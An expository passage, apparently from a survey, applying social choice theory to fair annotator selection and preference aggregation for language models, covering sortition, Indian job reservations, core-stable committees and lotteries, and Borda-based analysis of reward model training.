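Leximin's low diversity likely comes from its short list of panels. Equalising people's chances doesn't explain it, because the maximally random version has the same target chances and scores much better. The improvement over Legacy, however, is tiny.

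In another test, the researchers removed the quotas for one feature and checked how often panels met them anyway. For many combinations of pool and feature, the methods with short lists could never do so, while maximally random selection sometimes did. This matters because organisers can't set quotas for every characteristic that might affect a discussion. However, maximally random selection treats individuals less equally. Across 47 pools, the volunteer least likely to be selected had an average chance of 3.4% when all valid panels were equally likely, compared with 8.0% under Leximin.

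Diversity also differs from proportionality. In the example, the proportional panel has 3 young northerners, 10 young southerners, 9 old northerners and 3 old southerners. A panel with 6, 7, 6 and 6 members from those groups would have as many distinct combinations and less correlation between age and region. It would score at least as well on both measures while giving young northerners twice their share.

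If everyone accepted their invitation, organisers could draw the panel uniformly at random from the whole population, and every group would get its proportional share of seats on average. Ebadian and Micha ask what this guarantees when groups have no fixed boundaries. They treat people as closer together the more characteristics they share, and measure how well a panel represents someone by the distance to its nearest member, or to the second or third nearest if that person wants several similar members. They judge a panel by whether it is in the core, which means that no group could use its proportional share of the seats to choose representatives who are closer to every member of the group.

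Uniform selection comes within a factor of four of this standard on average, but a single panel can miss it by any amount because chance can exclude a large group. The researchers' alternative, FairGreedyCapture, expands a circle around every person until one contains enough people to deserve a seat. It sets those people aside, repeats the process until it has one circle per seat, and draws one member from each. Some people are split between circles so that everyone has the same overall chance of selection. Every panel is then within a factor of six of the core, so no group could use its share of the seats to bring all its members more than six times closer to their representatives.

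Ebadian and Micha tested both methods with panels of 40. In US census data with five features, one group of people with identical features made up about 8.3% of the population, enough for three seats. Uniform selection gave them fewer than three in 36% of trials, while FairGreedyCapture always gave them at least three. In British survey data with about 250 features, no such group was larger than 0.2% of the population, and uniform selection had no failures of this kind. A panel made up entirely of men can satisfy the core even if half the population are women, so the researchers suggest combining the circles with ordinary quotas.

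### One appointment and two guarantees

India reserves some government jobs and places at public educational institutions for disadvantaged groups. Vertical reservations set posts aside for historically oppressed groups, including the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes. A member of one of these groups who scores high enough for an open post takes it, leaving the reserved posts for others. Horizontal reservations guarantee a minimum number of posts to groups such as women and people with disabilities, both among the open posts and within each reserved category. Members who would have won a post without the guarantee count towards the minimum.

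A person can qualify for several horizontal guarantees. If an employer must appoint at least one woman and at least one person with a disability, a woman with a disability might satisfy both requirements (one-to-all matching) or only one (one-to-one matching). Sönmez and Yenmez (2021), who use these terms in *Can Economic Theory Be Informative for the Judiciary*, found that Indian law did not specify which convention applied.

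Suppose there are two posts, with one guaranteed to a woman and one to a person with a disability. Three people apply, listed here from the highest score to the lowest:

1. a woman with a disability
2. a man without a disability
3. a woman without a disability

Under one-to-all matching, the first candidate satisfies both guarantees, so the second post goes to the man on merit. Under one-to-one matching, she can fill only one guaranteed post. Because the employer counts her as the appointee with a disability, the women's post goes to the third candidate, who scored lower than the man.

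With one-to-one matching, the employer must also decide which guarantee each person fills. If the employer fills the women's post first and gives it to the top candidate, nobody is left for the disability post. The second job then goes to the man, and the disability guarantee is unmet even though a different assignment would have met both.

Sönmez and Yenmez solve this by leaving the assignments open until the end. Their rule goes down the list by score and selects a candidate only if that person increases the number of guarantees the selected group can fill, with each person filling at most one. Any remaining posts go to the highest scorers left. In the example, the top candidate fills one guarantee, and adding the man would not increase that number. The third candidate raises it to two, because the first can move to the disability post.

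The same flexibility helps candidates with higher scores. Suppose there is a third post and a fourth candidate, a man with a disability who has the lowest score. An employer who fills the women's post first would give it to the top candidate and the disability post to the fourth, leaving the last post for the man in second place. The new rule appoints the three highest scorers, which meets both guarantees with higher scores.

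Sönmez and Yenmez prove that, within a single category of posts, this is the only rule that meets three conditions:

- It fills as many guarantees as possible.
- It never passes over a candidate for someone with a lower score unless the swap would leave more guarantees unfilled.
- It leaves no post empty while eligible candidates remain.

They prefer one-to-one matching partly because it is easier to compute. Under one-to-all matching, one candidate's appointment can depend on another's. In the example, the man gets a job only because a woman with a disability satisfies both guarantees. Finding a suitable group then becomes computationally hard in general. They also note that many Indian employers announce separate numbers of posts for each combination of category and trait, which implies one-to-one matching. Chile and the citizens' assemblies use one-to-all matching, counting each member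 towards every group they belong to.

An earlier Indian rule shows how a procedure can disadvantage people who belong to two protected groups. From 1995, a woman from a Scheduled Caste generally couldn't take an open post guaranteed to women unless her score would have won an open post without the guarantee. A woman outside the reserved categories could therefore get the post with a lower score, and the Scheduled Caste candidate might have won it by not declaring her caste. A search of an Indian legal database found 2,067 cases about horizontal reservations in the Supreme Court and the state high courts as of June 2021.

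The Supreme Court abolished the rule in December 2020 and endorsed a procedure that lets women from every category compete for these posts. *Minimalist Market Design* (Sönmez, 2023) uses India's system as an example of a reform that changes only the faulty part of an institution. The Court did not settle how to count someone who qualifies for several horizontal guarantees.

### Choosing annotators

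Like the organizers of a citizens' assembly, a developer recruiting annotators can choose only from people willing to take part. The developer may also meet every quota for age and region yet have nobody from a particular age group in a particular region. Based on the assembly research, the developer could record each annotator's full combination of characteristics, estimate who is less likely to sign up, and choose at random among the panels that meet the quotas.

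Unlike assembly organisers, developers can also correct a shortage by reweighting labels. If only 3 of the 12 young northerners sign up, each of their labels can count four times. This restores the cell's proportional weight, but one careless annotator then controls a third of it. Reweighting can't help a cell with no annotators.

Balance across the whole panel doesn't guarantee balance on each prompt. If each comparison goes to one annotator, as most did for InstructGPT, each judgment comes from only one cell. Random assignment evens this out over thousands of similar prompts. But if a topic comes up in only ten comparisons, random assignment has about a 28% chance of missing a cell that makes up 12% of the panel.

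The right counting convention depends on what the developer has promised. Proportional shares require one-to-all counting, because the shares of overlapping groups add up to more than 100%. One-to-one counting suits minimum numbers. Suppose a developer wants at least 15 annotators with disabilities and at least 15 aged over 70. Under one-to-all counting, the same 15 people could meet both targets. One-to-one counting requires at least 30 people, although all 30 could be over 70 and have a disability. Only a quota for a specific combination of age and disability would prevent that.

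Quotas also give people a reason to misreport their characteristics, especially if the work is paid. Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, explain that Leximin can let volunteers guarantee themselves a seat by claiming features that the panel needs. They designed Goldilocks to limit this, by choosing the selection chances that minimise

(highest chance / average chance) + (average chance / lowest chance)

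The first term limits what anyone can gain by lying, and the second keeps honest volunteers from being shut out. In most of the real assembly pools studied, Goldilocks came close to the best possible values for both the highest and lowest chance of selection.

None of this research measures whether a better-balanced panel makes different decisions. In India, a fair rule for appointments directly helps the people it selects because the post is the benefit. An annotator's job, however, matters to the model's users only if the annotator's judgments resemble theirs, and how well group membership predicts opinions is a separate empirical question.

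Assembly members also deliberate. A lone young northerner on a panel of 25 can describe a problem the others hadn't considered, propose a compromise and change the final recommendation, so even one member from each cell is valuable. An annotator, by contrast, usually only marks which of two responses is better. If 24 annotators prefer one response and a young northerner prefers the other, that one label slightly narrows the gap between the responses' scores, and a strongly optimised model may still give the majority's choice every time.

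## Theorems on groups defined by what their members want

Quotas protect only the groups that somebody listed in advance. Another branch of voting theory needs no list. People state which outcomes they approve of, and the theory protects every large enough group whose wishes have enough in common. These groups can overlap in any way, and one person can belong to thousands of them, but some outcome always satisfies them all, whether it is a committee or a lottery over responses.

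### Four voters and eight seats

In an approval election, each of n voters approves any number of candidates, and the winners form a committee with k seats. Voters prefer committees with more of the candidates they approve. The quota n/k is the number of voters who deserve one seat. With 100 voters and five seats, the quota is 20, so a group of 40 deserves two seats.

Avramidis, de Berg and Schmidt-Kraepelin (2026), in *Best-of-Both-Worlds Proportionality in Structured Committee Elections*, define several standards of proportionality. For approvals, three of them amount to the following:

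- **Justified representation (JR).** If a group deserves at least one seat and all its members approve the same candidate, at least one member must approve somebody on the committee.
- **Extended justified representation (EJR).** If a group deserves at least ℓ seats and all its members approve the same ℓ candidates, at least one member must approve at least ℓ people on the committee.
- **The core.** No group can fill just the seats it deserves with candidates of its own choosing and give every member more approved candidates than the actual committee does.

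Requiring "at least one member" to be satisfied is stronger than it sounds, because the conditions also apply to every smaller group within the group. Under JR, if the group would still deserve a seat without its satisfied members, at least one of the remaining members must also be satisfied. So for any candidate, the supporters who have nobody they approve of on the committee always number less than one quota.

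An example in *Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections* (Becker, Greger and Peters, 2026) shows how the standards differ. Four voters choose eight of ten candidates, so each voter deserves two seats. Ana approves candidates 1, 2 and 3; Ben approves 1, 2 and 4; and Cleo and Dev both approve 5 to 10.

| Candidates left out | Approved winners for Ana, Ben, Cleo, Dev | JR | EJR | Core |
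|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 1, 2, 6, 6 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 and 4 | 2, 2, 6, 6 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 9 and 10 | 3, 3, 4, 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first committee fails EJR because Ana alone deserves two seats and approves three candidates, but only one of them wins. The second satisfies EJR. Ana and Ben together deserve four seats, but they agree on only two candidates, so EJR guarantees them no more than two. The second committee is still not in the core, because Ana and Ben could fill their four seats with candidates 1 to 4 and get three approved candidates each. The core thus protects groups whose members share some opinions but not others.

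### Why a committee in the core always exists

It was an open question from 2017 until September 2026 whether every approval election has a committee in the core. *Core Existence in Approval-Based Committee Elections with up to Seven Voter Types* (Becker, Greger and Peters, 2026) had already proved that one exists when there are at most seven different approval sets. That covers the earlier example of 100 people, who have only four different rankings. The September proof shows that one exists for any number of approval sets. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra found the voting rule and the proof during a long interactive session with researchers who had set out to find an approximate solution. A version of the proof written for the proof checker Lean confirms the theorem.

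The proof uses imaginary payments. Every voter has one unit of money, pays some of it to committee members they approve, and keeps the rest as a reserve. A committee is in the core if there are payments that meet four conditions:

- **P1.** Each voter's payments and reserve add up to 1.
- **P2.** No voter pays any single committee member more than the voter's own reserve.
- **P3.** For each losing candidate, the reserves of the voters who approve that candidate add up to less than n/k.
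- **P4.** No committee member receives more than n/k in total.

To see why, suppose a group S wants to replace the committee with its own choice T. Let each member of S pay approved candidates who were already on the committee the same as before, and pay each approved newcomer an amount equal to the member's whole reserve, even if the total is more than the member has. Each member approves more candidates in T than on the old committee, so T has an approved newcomer to replace each approved winner it drops, plus at least one extra. By P2, the member pays each replacement at least as much as they paid the winner it replaces, and the payment to the extra newcomer equals their reserve. By P1, each member therefore pays at least 1 in total, so T collects at least as much money as S has members.

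But under P3 and P4, each newcomer gets less than n/k and each of the others gets at most n/k, so T collects less than n/k times its number of seats. S therefore has too few members to deserve that many seats, so its objection fails.

The remaining task is to find a committee with such payments. An older rule, proportional approval voting (PAV), comes close. A voter who approves u winners adds 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/u to a committee's score, and the committee with the highest total wins. If all voters divide their money equally among their approved winners and their reserve, the winning committee meets P1, P2 and P3. It can still fail P4. In the example, the committee without candidates 3 and 4 ties for the highest PAV score. Ana and Ben each pay a third to candidates 1 and 2, so each candidate receives 2/3, above the limit of 1/2. If the payments are lowered to meet P4, candidates 1 and 2 can take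 at most 1 of the 2 units that Ana and Ben have between them. One of the two voters then keeps at least 1/2, so candidate 3 or 4 violates P3.

Becker and colleagues replace the PAV score with harmonic entropy, which also works for unequal payments. An equal division into d parts scores 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(d − 1), as in PAV. To score an unequal division, they first even it out by adding new parts one at a time. They move money from the largest existing parts into each new part until it is level with them, and stop when all the parts are equal. The score is that of the final equal division, minus the size of the largest part before each step. Suppose Ana keeps 1/2 and pays 1/4 to each of two winners. One step turns this into four quarters, so the score is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/2, or about 1.33. Dividing her money into equal thirds would score 1.5.

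A committee's value is the highest total score that any payments meeting P1, P2 and P4 can achieve. The harmonic entropy rule chooses the committee with the highest value.

| Candidates left out | PAV score | Harmonic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 7.90 | 7.57 |
| 4 and 10 | 7.90 | 7.79 |
| 9 and 10 | 7.83 | 7.83 |

Here the rule gives four seats to each pair of voters, while PAV prefers the other two committees.

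The chosen committee must also meet P3. Suppose it doesn't, so that the supporters of some losing candidate hold at least n/k in reserve. Two changes would then produce a better committee:

1. Add the candidate. Each supporter's money gets a new part, which raises their score by the size of their largest part. By P2 that is their reserve, so the total rises by at least n/k. If the newcomer would receive more than P4 allows, a blend of the old and new payments stays within the limit and still gains n/k.
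2. Remove somebody. The voters have n units of money and there are now k + 1 members, so at least one member receives no more than n/(k + 1), even if voters spend as much of their reserves as P4 permits. Becker and colleagues show that removing this member costs at most that amount.

The swap raises the committee's value by at least n/k − n/(k + 1), which is more than zero. This is a contradiction, because the committee was chosen to have the highest value.

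Finding the committee with the highest value is NP-hard. But the argument requires only a committee that no single swap can improve by n/k − n/(k + 1) or more, and a local search can find one in polynomial time. It starts with any committee, uses linear programming to estimate the value of each possible swap, and makes any swap that gains at least half that amount. Because the value has an upper limit, the search ends after at most 2k(k + 1)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k) swaps. For ten seats, this is at most 644 swaps, regardless of the number of voters.

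### Lotteries and the product of utilities

A lottery over responses divides probability instead of seats. Each of n people controls a share of 1/n, and a person's utility is the chance of getting a response they approve. A lottery is in the core if no coalition could use its own share alone to give every member a higher utility than the whole lottery does. In the 100-person example, if people approve their top two responses, always giving response b is not in the core. The 48 old people never get a response they approve, but they could put their 48% on c, which they all approve.

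Lotteries in the core always exist, and one way to find them is to imagine a market. Each of the n people has a budget of 1/n and faces personal prices for each response. In a Lindahl equilibrium, everybody chooses the same lottery as the best they can afford. The personal prices for a response add up to 1 per unit of probability if the lottery gives it positive probability, and to at most 1 otherwise. Kroer and Peters (2025), in *Computing Lindahl Equilibrium for Public Goods with and without Funding Caps*, give a short proof that this lottery is in the core. If a coalition could use its share of the probability in a way that every member preferred, no member could afford that option at their own prices, or they would have chosen it already. The members' combined payments for it would therefore exceed their combined budgets. But the prices add up to at most 1 per unit of probability, so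 the combined payments can't exceed the coalition's share, which equals the combined budgets.

When any response can receive all the probability, a Lindahl equilibrium is the same as the lottery that maximises the product of everybody's utilities. The product is zero if anyone has no chance of an approved response, so this lottery gives everyone some chance of one. A lottery maximises the product exactly when the sum of 1/utility over the people who approve a response equals n, the number of people, for every response with positive probability and is at most n for every other response.

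The rule gives very different lotteries in the 100-person example depending on how many responses people approve.

| Responses each person approves | Lottery with the highest product |
|---|---|
| First choice | 12% a, 40% b, 36% c, 12% d |
| Top two | 52% for a and b together, 48% for c and d together |
| Top three | 50% a, 50% d |

If people approve only their first choice, the result is the same as random dictatorship and satisfies intersectional proportionality.

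If they approve their top two, all the young approve a and b, and all the old approve c and d. Let x be the total probability of a and b. The product is x to the power 52 times (1 − x) to the power 48, which is highest at x = 52%. Maximising it doesn't determine how to divide the 52% between a and b, or the 48% between c and d, because each age group approves both of its responses. The lottery could therefore be 52% b and 48% d, which never gives any northerner their favourite response.

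The northerners have no claim as a group because no response has the approval of all 48. The young ones approve a and b, and the old ones approve c and d. Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2017), in *Fair mixing*, prove that the product rule gives a group an average utility at least equal to its share of the population if all its members approve some common response. By the optimality test, the sum of 1/utility over a group of s people who approve the same response is at most n. The group's average of 1/utility is then at most n/s, so its average utility is at least s/n. This argument doesn't apply without a common response. The northerners still average 49% utility in the example, but only because they also belong to the young or the old.

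If people approve their top three, each rejects only their last choice. Both a and d have 88 supporters, while b has 64 and c has 60. The 76 young southerners and old northerners approve both a and d. The remaining people are 12 young northerners, who reject d, and 12 old southerners, who reject a. These two groups are the same size, so the lottery gives a and d probability 1/2 each. The sums in the optimality test are 100 for a and d, 88 for b and 84 for c, so moving probability to b or c would lower the product.

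The 76 people whose favourites are b and c never get them, but they always get a response they approve. The earlier lottery in proportion to cell size (12% a, 40% b, 36% c and 12% d) is not in the core here. Under that lottery, young southerners get a response they approve 64% of the time and old northerners 60%. Together these two cells control 76% of the probability and could put it all on a, which both approve. Proportional shares for favourites can therefore conflict with stability against coalitions when people approve more than one response.

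The product rule also gives people reasons to misreport their approvals. Aziz and colleagues cite an earlier theorem that no rule can remove this incentive while also being efficient (leaving no way to make somebody better off at nobody's expense) and guaranteeing everybody a utility of at least 1/n. They suggest the conditional utilitarian rule, a variant of random dictatorship that gives up efficiency so that nobody ever gains by misreporting. It gives each person's share to whichever of their approved responses has the most supporters overall, split equally if there is a tie. In the example, it produces the same lotteries as the product rule, with the 52% and 48% split equally within each pair if people approve their top two. In other cases it can be less efficient.

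### Replies that present several viewpoints

A single reply can contain more than one response, so theorems about committees apply to it. *For Questions of Ought, AI Could Use Some SAGE Advice* (2026) proposes simulation-augmented generation, a method for answering questions about what people should do or think. The model chooses a relevant population, simulates the views of individuals from it, and combines those views into one reply that discloses whom it simulated.

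The number of viewpoints in the reply determines how large a group must be to deserve one. In the 100-person example with two viewpoints, the quota is 50. If people approve their top two responses, the 48 old people fall just short, and a reply containing only a and b is in the core. The Droop quota, n/(k + 1), protects smaller groups. Under it, a group deserves a viewpoint if it has more than that many members, here a third of the population, so the reply must contain one viewpoint from each side. Becker and colleagues prove that the core always exists under this stricter standard too.

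Another option is to vary the viewpoints between replies so that the averages are right. Avramidis and colleagues analyse a method called systematic rounding. Suppose a and b should each appear in 52% of two-viewpoint replies, and c and d in 48%. The method places segments of these lengths end to end, in the order a, b, c, d, on a line of length 2. It then picks a random point in the first unit and uses the viewpoints at that point and exactly one unit further along. This pairs a with c in 48% of replies, b with d in another 48%, and a with b in the remaining 4%.

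Avramidis and colleagues show that if the responses can be ordered so that each person approves an unbroken stretch, as they can here, then every draw is in the core whenever the averages are. Some approval elections have no such order, and in those it can be impossible to have averages in the core and also satisfy JR in every draw.

Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation*, study how to choose k viewpoints when each of n people gives each response a numerical reward. Their rule gives each person a budget of 1 and gradually lowers the reward at which a person counts as supporting a response. When a response's supporters have n/k left between them, they spend it to include that response in the reply.

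With three viewpoints in the 100-person example, a place costs 33.3. Suppose everybody gives the same reward to their first choice, the same lower reward to their second, and so on. The 40 supporters of b and the 36 supporters of c can each buy their favourite immediately. The remaining money is spread across all four cells, so neither a nor d can collect enough until the threshold reaches everybody's last choice, and a tie-break then decides between them.

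The rule guarantees a version of proportional justified representation, a standard that falls between JR and EJR for approvals. If a group deserves ℓ places and every member gives some response outside the reply a reward of at least t, then the reply must contain at least ℓ responses that each earn at least t from some member. If it had fewer, the group would have had enough money left to buy that outside response. The guarantee is weaker than EJR because the ℓ responses can be liked by different members.

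Asking millions of simulated people for every reply would be too slow. Kraiczy and colleagues show that a random sample can replace the full population if people's rewards depend in a similar way on the same features of the responses. The required sample size is ln(2kN/δ)/(2ε²), where k is the number of viewpoints, N is the population, δ is the permitted chance of failure and ε is the extra share a group needs before the guarantee applies. For eight billion people, ten viewpoints, a 5% chance of failure and an ε of four percentage points, the sample is about 9,000 people. The guarantee is looser than for a full population, since a group's representatives may be up to four times as far from it in the space of opinions. To save more time, a small model predicts where each simulated person's answer would fall in this space, and only the k people chosen on that basis generate full answers.

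The researchers tested this on simulations of 310 people who had discussed the 2024 US campus protests on the platform Remesh, and of 300 users of a Reddit forum for personal advice, sampled from a dataset of 4,567. For every reply size from three to ten, their method met the standard more often than choosing at random or using k-means, a common clustering method. All three methods did worse as replies got longer, perhaps because longer replies must represent smaller groups. The tests compared the chosen answers with the other simulated answers, so they don't show whether the simulations represented real people correctly. They also didn't cover the last step, in which the model merges the viewpoints into one text and could still give most of the space to one of them.

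One test prompt asked whether pension fund managers should be allowed to weigh ethical or political factors. About 80% of the simulated people agreed. With four viewpoints the quota was 25%, so the roughly 20% who disagreed were not guaranteed a place. Random choice and k-means both included a dissenting answer, but both failed the standard because they left too few places for the different views among those who agreed. A developer who wants to tell users that a fifth of people disagree would need more viewpoints or a different standard.

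### What approvals leave out

These theorems assume that people say which responses they approve, but preference data for language models usually consist of pairwise comparisons. A comparison shows that an old southerner prefers c to b, but not whether they find both acceptable or neither. Even a complete ranking leaves this open, and the answer can change the outcome. Suppose everybody approves their top three responses except the young southerners, who approve only b. The product rule then changes from half a and half d to 53% b and 47% c, although nobody's ranking has changed. Developers could ask annotators to mark acceptable responses, but strict annotators would then have a different influence from lenient ones with the same tastes.

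Approvals also ignore how strongly people feel. For lotteries this is easy to fix, since a Lindahl equilibrium still exists and is in the core when people give each response a numerical value. It is harder for committees, because, as Avramidis and colleagues note, there may be no committee in the core when each voter scores the candidates and values a committee by the sum of its members' scores.

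Groups defined by recorded attributes get no protection unless their members want some of the same things. That may be reasonable if proportionality is meant to give people responses they like. It is less satisfactory if a developer has promised influence to northerners as such, perhaps because they have been ignored before or because their approvals were recorded badly. The developer could look for an outcome in the core that also meets attribute quotas, though the existence theorems don't guarantee one. In the 100-person example, if people approve their top three, the earlier lottery with 48% a, 4% b and 48% d is in the core and satisfies marginal proportionality, even though it rarely gives most people their first choice.

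## Theorems on what one reward function can express

A reward model's scores rank responses in a single order, and strong optimisation moves the policy towards the top. The model has nothing to divide among groups, whereas a committee can divide its seats and a lottery can divide probability. Several theorems describe how much information a single order can hold about people's disagreements.

### Arrow's and Sen's theorems

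The best-known limit on collective rankings is Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1951, which Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applies to human feedback. Arrow considered rules that turn any set of individual rankings into one collective ranking. With three or more alternatives, no rule meets all four of these conditions:

- **Unanimity.** If everybody prefers y to z, the collective ranking puts y above z.
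- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The collective order of y and z depends only on how each person ranks y against z.
- **Transitivity.** If the collective ranking puts x above y and y above z, it also puts x above z.
- **No dictator.** There is nobody whose preferences always become the collective ones.

A profile from Mishra's paper shows why independence is difficult to meet. Suppose 30% of people rank three responses in the order xyz, 45% in the order yzx and 25% in the order zxy. Response y has the most first choices. But if z were removed, its supporters would switch to x, which would beat y 55% to 45%. The order of x and y therefore depends on whether z is an option.

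Mishra concludes that no voting rule can train a model in a fully democratic way, and recommends that developers disclose the rule they use. For reward models, the theorem is mainly useful for identifying which of its conditions training must violate. Scores always produce a transitive order. If every response can have its own score, training also respects unanimity and has no dictator, so it must violate independence.

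Arrow's theorem applies to rules that output a ranking, so it doesn't rule out a proportional lottery. One such lottery, random dictatorship, adopts one person's ranking at each draw, so the "dictator" changes from draw to draw. Each adopted ranking meets the first three conditions.

Amartya Sen's theorem concerns private choices. Suppose at least two people each have a pair of outcomes that only they should decide between. No rule can always respect both people's decisions and also avoid every outcome that everybody likes less than some alternative. Mishra illustrates this with three possible outputs about a political party:

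1. The party is fascist.
2. The party is not fascist.
3. The party has a complicated agenda that fits neither description.

Output 2 satisfies every condition in the example in Mishra's paper, so the rankings there don't conflict, but a small change creates a conflict. If annotator A ranks the outputs 3, 1, 2 and annotator B ranks them 1, 2, 3, no output satisfies every condition. A decides between outputs 1 and 3 and prefers 3, which rules out 1. B decides between 2 and 3 and prefers 2, which rules out 3. Both prefer 1 to 2, which rules out 2.

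Mishra infers that no model trained on feedback can respect everybody's private preferences, which seems too strong. Neither annotator seems to have a private right over a statement about a party that the model makes to everybody. Sen's original example was about who reads a novel, which is more personal. If the private matter is the reply a user receives, a model that adapts to its users can respect all their choices. Unanimity then conflicts with those choices only if people also care about what the model tells others.

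Dai and Fleisig warn against reading Arrow's theorem as proof that direct public input can't work, since the right conditions depend on the decision. Some conditions lose their meaning when the goal is to score an unlimited number of responses. For instance, a rule against ties has no clear equivalent because there is no single winner. Strategic voting is also less of a concern with so many responses. Unanimity still makes sense, but it has to cover people and responses outside the training data. In their version, if everyone in the population prefers y to z by more than some margin, y's score must exceed z's by more than that margin.

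### Why training ranks responses by Borda score

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that standard training ranks the responses to a prompt by Borda score, which comes from an eighteenth-century voting rule. The proof assumes that the developer knows p(y, z), the exact share of people who prefer y to z, for every pair in a pool of responses, and that training can assign any score to each response.

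Let q(y, z) be the share that the Bradley-Terry formula predicts from the scores. If the score of y rises slightly, the total loss changes in proportion to the average of q(y, z) − p(y, z) over responses z drawn from the pool. At the lowest possible loss this average must be zero, so

average of q(y, z) over z = average of p(y, z) over z

The right-hand side is the Borda score of y. The left-hand side is the average of 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(z)))), which increases with r(y). One response therefore has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

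This also explains why unrestricted training respects unanimity. If everybody prefers y to z, then anyone who prefers z to a third response also prefers y to that third response. So y has the higher Borda score.

Borda scoring gives a response 3 points for each first place, 2 for each second, 1 for each third and 0 for each last. In the 100-person example, the totals are 152 for a, 156 for b, 144 for c and 148 for d. The fitted rewards, in the same order, are close together at about 0.02, 0.06, −0.06 and −0.02. If the starting model gives all four responses equal probability, the tuned policy depends on β as follows.

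| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who rank it first | 12% | 40% | 36% | 12% |
| Policy with β = 1 | 25% | 27% | 24% | 24% |
| Policy with β = 10 | 28% | 41% | 12% | 19% |
| Policy with β = 50 | 12% | 86% | 0% | 2% |
| Policy with no KL penalty | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

No value of β makes the policy match the population's proportions. Response c is the favourite of 36 people, yet it always gets the lowest probability. Without the KL penalty, the policy always outputs b, which 36 people rank last.

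Halpern and colleagues describe Borda scores as favouring compromises that no group strongly opposes. Response a fits that description better than b, since only 12 people rank it last. It still loses because b's 28 additional first places outweigh its additional last places.

The result changes again if the developer keeps only the majority's verdict on each pair. Training then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head votes they win. The order stays the same in this example, with b winning three votes, a two, d one and c none. But each 52 to 48 vote now counts as unanimous, so the loss keeps falling as the gaps between scores grow. With enough training, the policy could give b almost every time, even at a small β.

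Borda scores also depend on which responses are in the pool. In an example from *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025), two labellers rank three responses x, y, z from best to worst, and three rank them z, x, y. Response z beats each of the others by three votes to two, but x has a higher Borda score, 70% against 60%, because all five labellers prefer it to y.

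If the pool contains four paraphrases of z, and labellers choose between the paraphrases at random, the Borda score of x falls to 52%, while each version of z has 54%. Adding paraphrases has changed the winner without any change in the labellers' opinions. This violation of independence matters in practice because language models often produce many versions of the same answer.

Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that weights each response by how much of the space of possible responses lies closer to it than to any other in the pool, so near-copies share weight. The developer still has to choose how to measure the distance between responses, and that choice affects the scores.

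### When majorities go in circles

Borda scores produce an order even when majorities don't. Take the earlier Condorcet cycle, with a third of people holding each of the rankings xyz, yzx and zxy, so that every majority is two-thirds. To match one of these votes, the Bradley-Terry formula needs a gap of log 2 between the two scores. The three gaps would add up to 3 log 2, or about 2.08. But for any scores at all,

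(r(x) − r(y)) + (r(y) − r(z)) + (r(z) − r(x)) = 0

Therefore, no set of scores can match all three votes. Equal scores give the lowest loss, predict a 50% vote for every pair, and leave the starting policy unchanged.

A small difference in group size upsets this balance. If the three groups have 34, 33 and 33 members, x has a slightly higher Borda score than the others. A policy with no KL penalty would then always give x, even though 66 of the 100 people prefer z to x.

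Liu and colleagues prove that, if there are no ties, some set of scores agrees with every majority exactly when there is no Condorcet cycle. A cycle rules out such scores, by the argument above. If there is no cycle, the responses can be listed so that each one beats all those after it, and any scores that decrease down the list agree with every majority.

Matching the size of each majority is harder. The 100-person example has no cycle, but every head-to-head vote is 52 to 48, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.08. If b and a are 0.08 apart and a and d are another 0.08 apart, the gap between b and d is 0.16, twice what is needed to match their vote.

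How often cycles occur depends on how people's rankings arise. Liu and colleagues sampled many ways of dividing a population among the six possible rankings of three responses, and about 6% of these divisions produced a cycle. Their main theorem on cycles assumes a fixed panel of at least three annotators, each equally likely to give any ranking of n responses. A cycle then becomes almost certain as n grows, because the probability of at least one is at least 1 − c₁exp(−c₂n) for positive constants c₁ and c₂.

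They prove a similar result for the Luce model. Each response has a weight reflecting its popularity, and an annotator builds a ranking from the top by repeatedly drawing one of the remaining responses with probability proportional to its weight. The theorem requires the weights to stay within fixed limits as responses are added, so no response can be far more popular than all the rest.

If people rank three responses at random, by contrast, adding annotators raises the chance of a cycle only from 5.6% with three annotators toward a limit of 8.8%. In the Luce model with unequal weights, the chance of a cycle approaches zero as the panel grows. The share of people who prefer y to z approaches the weight of y divided by the combined weight of y and z. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with each weight written as the exponential of a score, so scores fit the panel's preferences exactly in the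 limit.

The theorem is therefore mainly about small panels that judge many responses, where cycles can arise by chance from who was on the panel. It gives little evidence that the wider population has cyclic preferences. A cycle among three poor responses would also matter less than a cycle among the best ones.

### Scores that depend on features

A real reward model has to score responses that nobody has judged, so it can't learn a separate score for every response. It represents each response as a list of numbers, called features or an embedding, and computes the score from those. In the simplest case, the score is a weighted sum of the features, and training sets the weights.

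*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that a linear reward can reverse a preference that every annotator shares. The theorem covers the Bradley-Terry loss and a broad family of other convex losses. The example below simplifies the paper's construction from six responses to four. Each response has two features. 60% of people give the features weights of 1 and 3, and the other 40% give them weights of −1 and 0.

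| Response | Features | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2, 1 | 5 | −2 | 0.51 |
| b | 1, 1 | 4 | −1 | 0.31 |
| c | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| e | −0.002, 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.002 | −0.0003 |

Everybody prefers e to c, but the fitted reward ranks c higher. The two camps disagree about all the other comparisons, and weights of about 0.20 and 0.11 give the best compromise on those. To rank e above c, the second weight would have to be more than twice the first. That would worsen the fit on the other comparisons and barely reduce the loss on this one, because e and c have almost identical features.

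The error is also too small to matter in this example. Even with β at 50, a starting model that gave c and e equal probability would end up giving c only about 1.5% more often than e. The theorem proves that reversals can happen but doesn't establish how often large ones occur in practice.

Ge and colleagues prove that every linear rule that uses only the winner of each head-to-head vote can also violate unanimity. They propose a rule that fills a ranking from the top. Each position goes to the response with the most head-to-head wins, among those that a linear reward could place there without reversing a unanimous preference. The resulting ranking matches every majority preference whenever a linear reward can. The rule assumes that each annotator's ranking also fits a linear reward.

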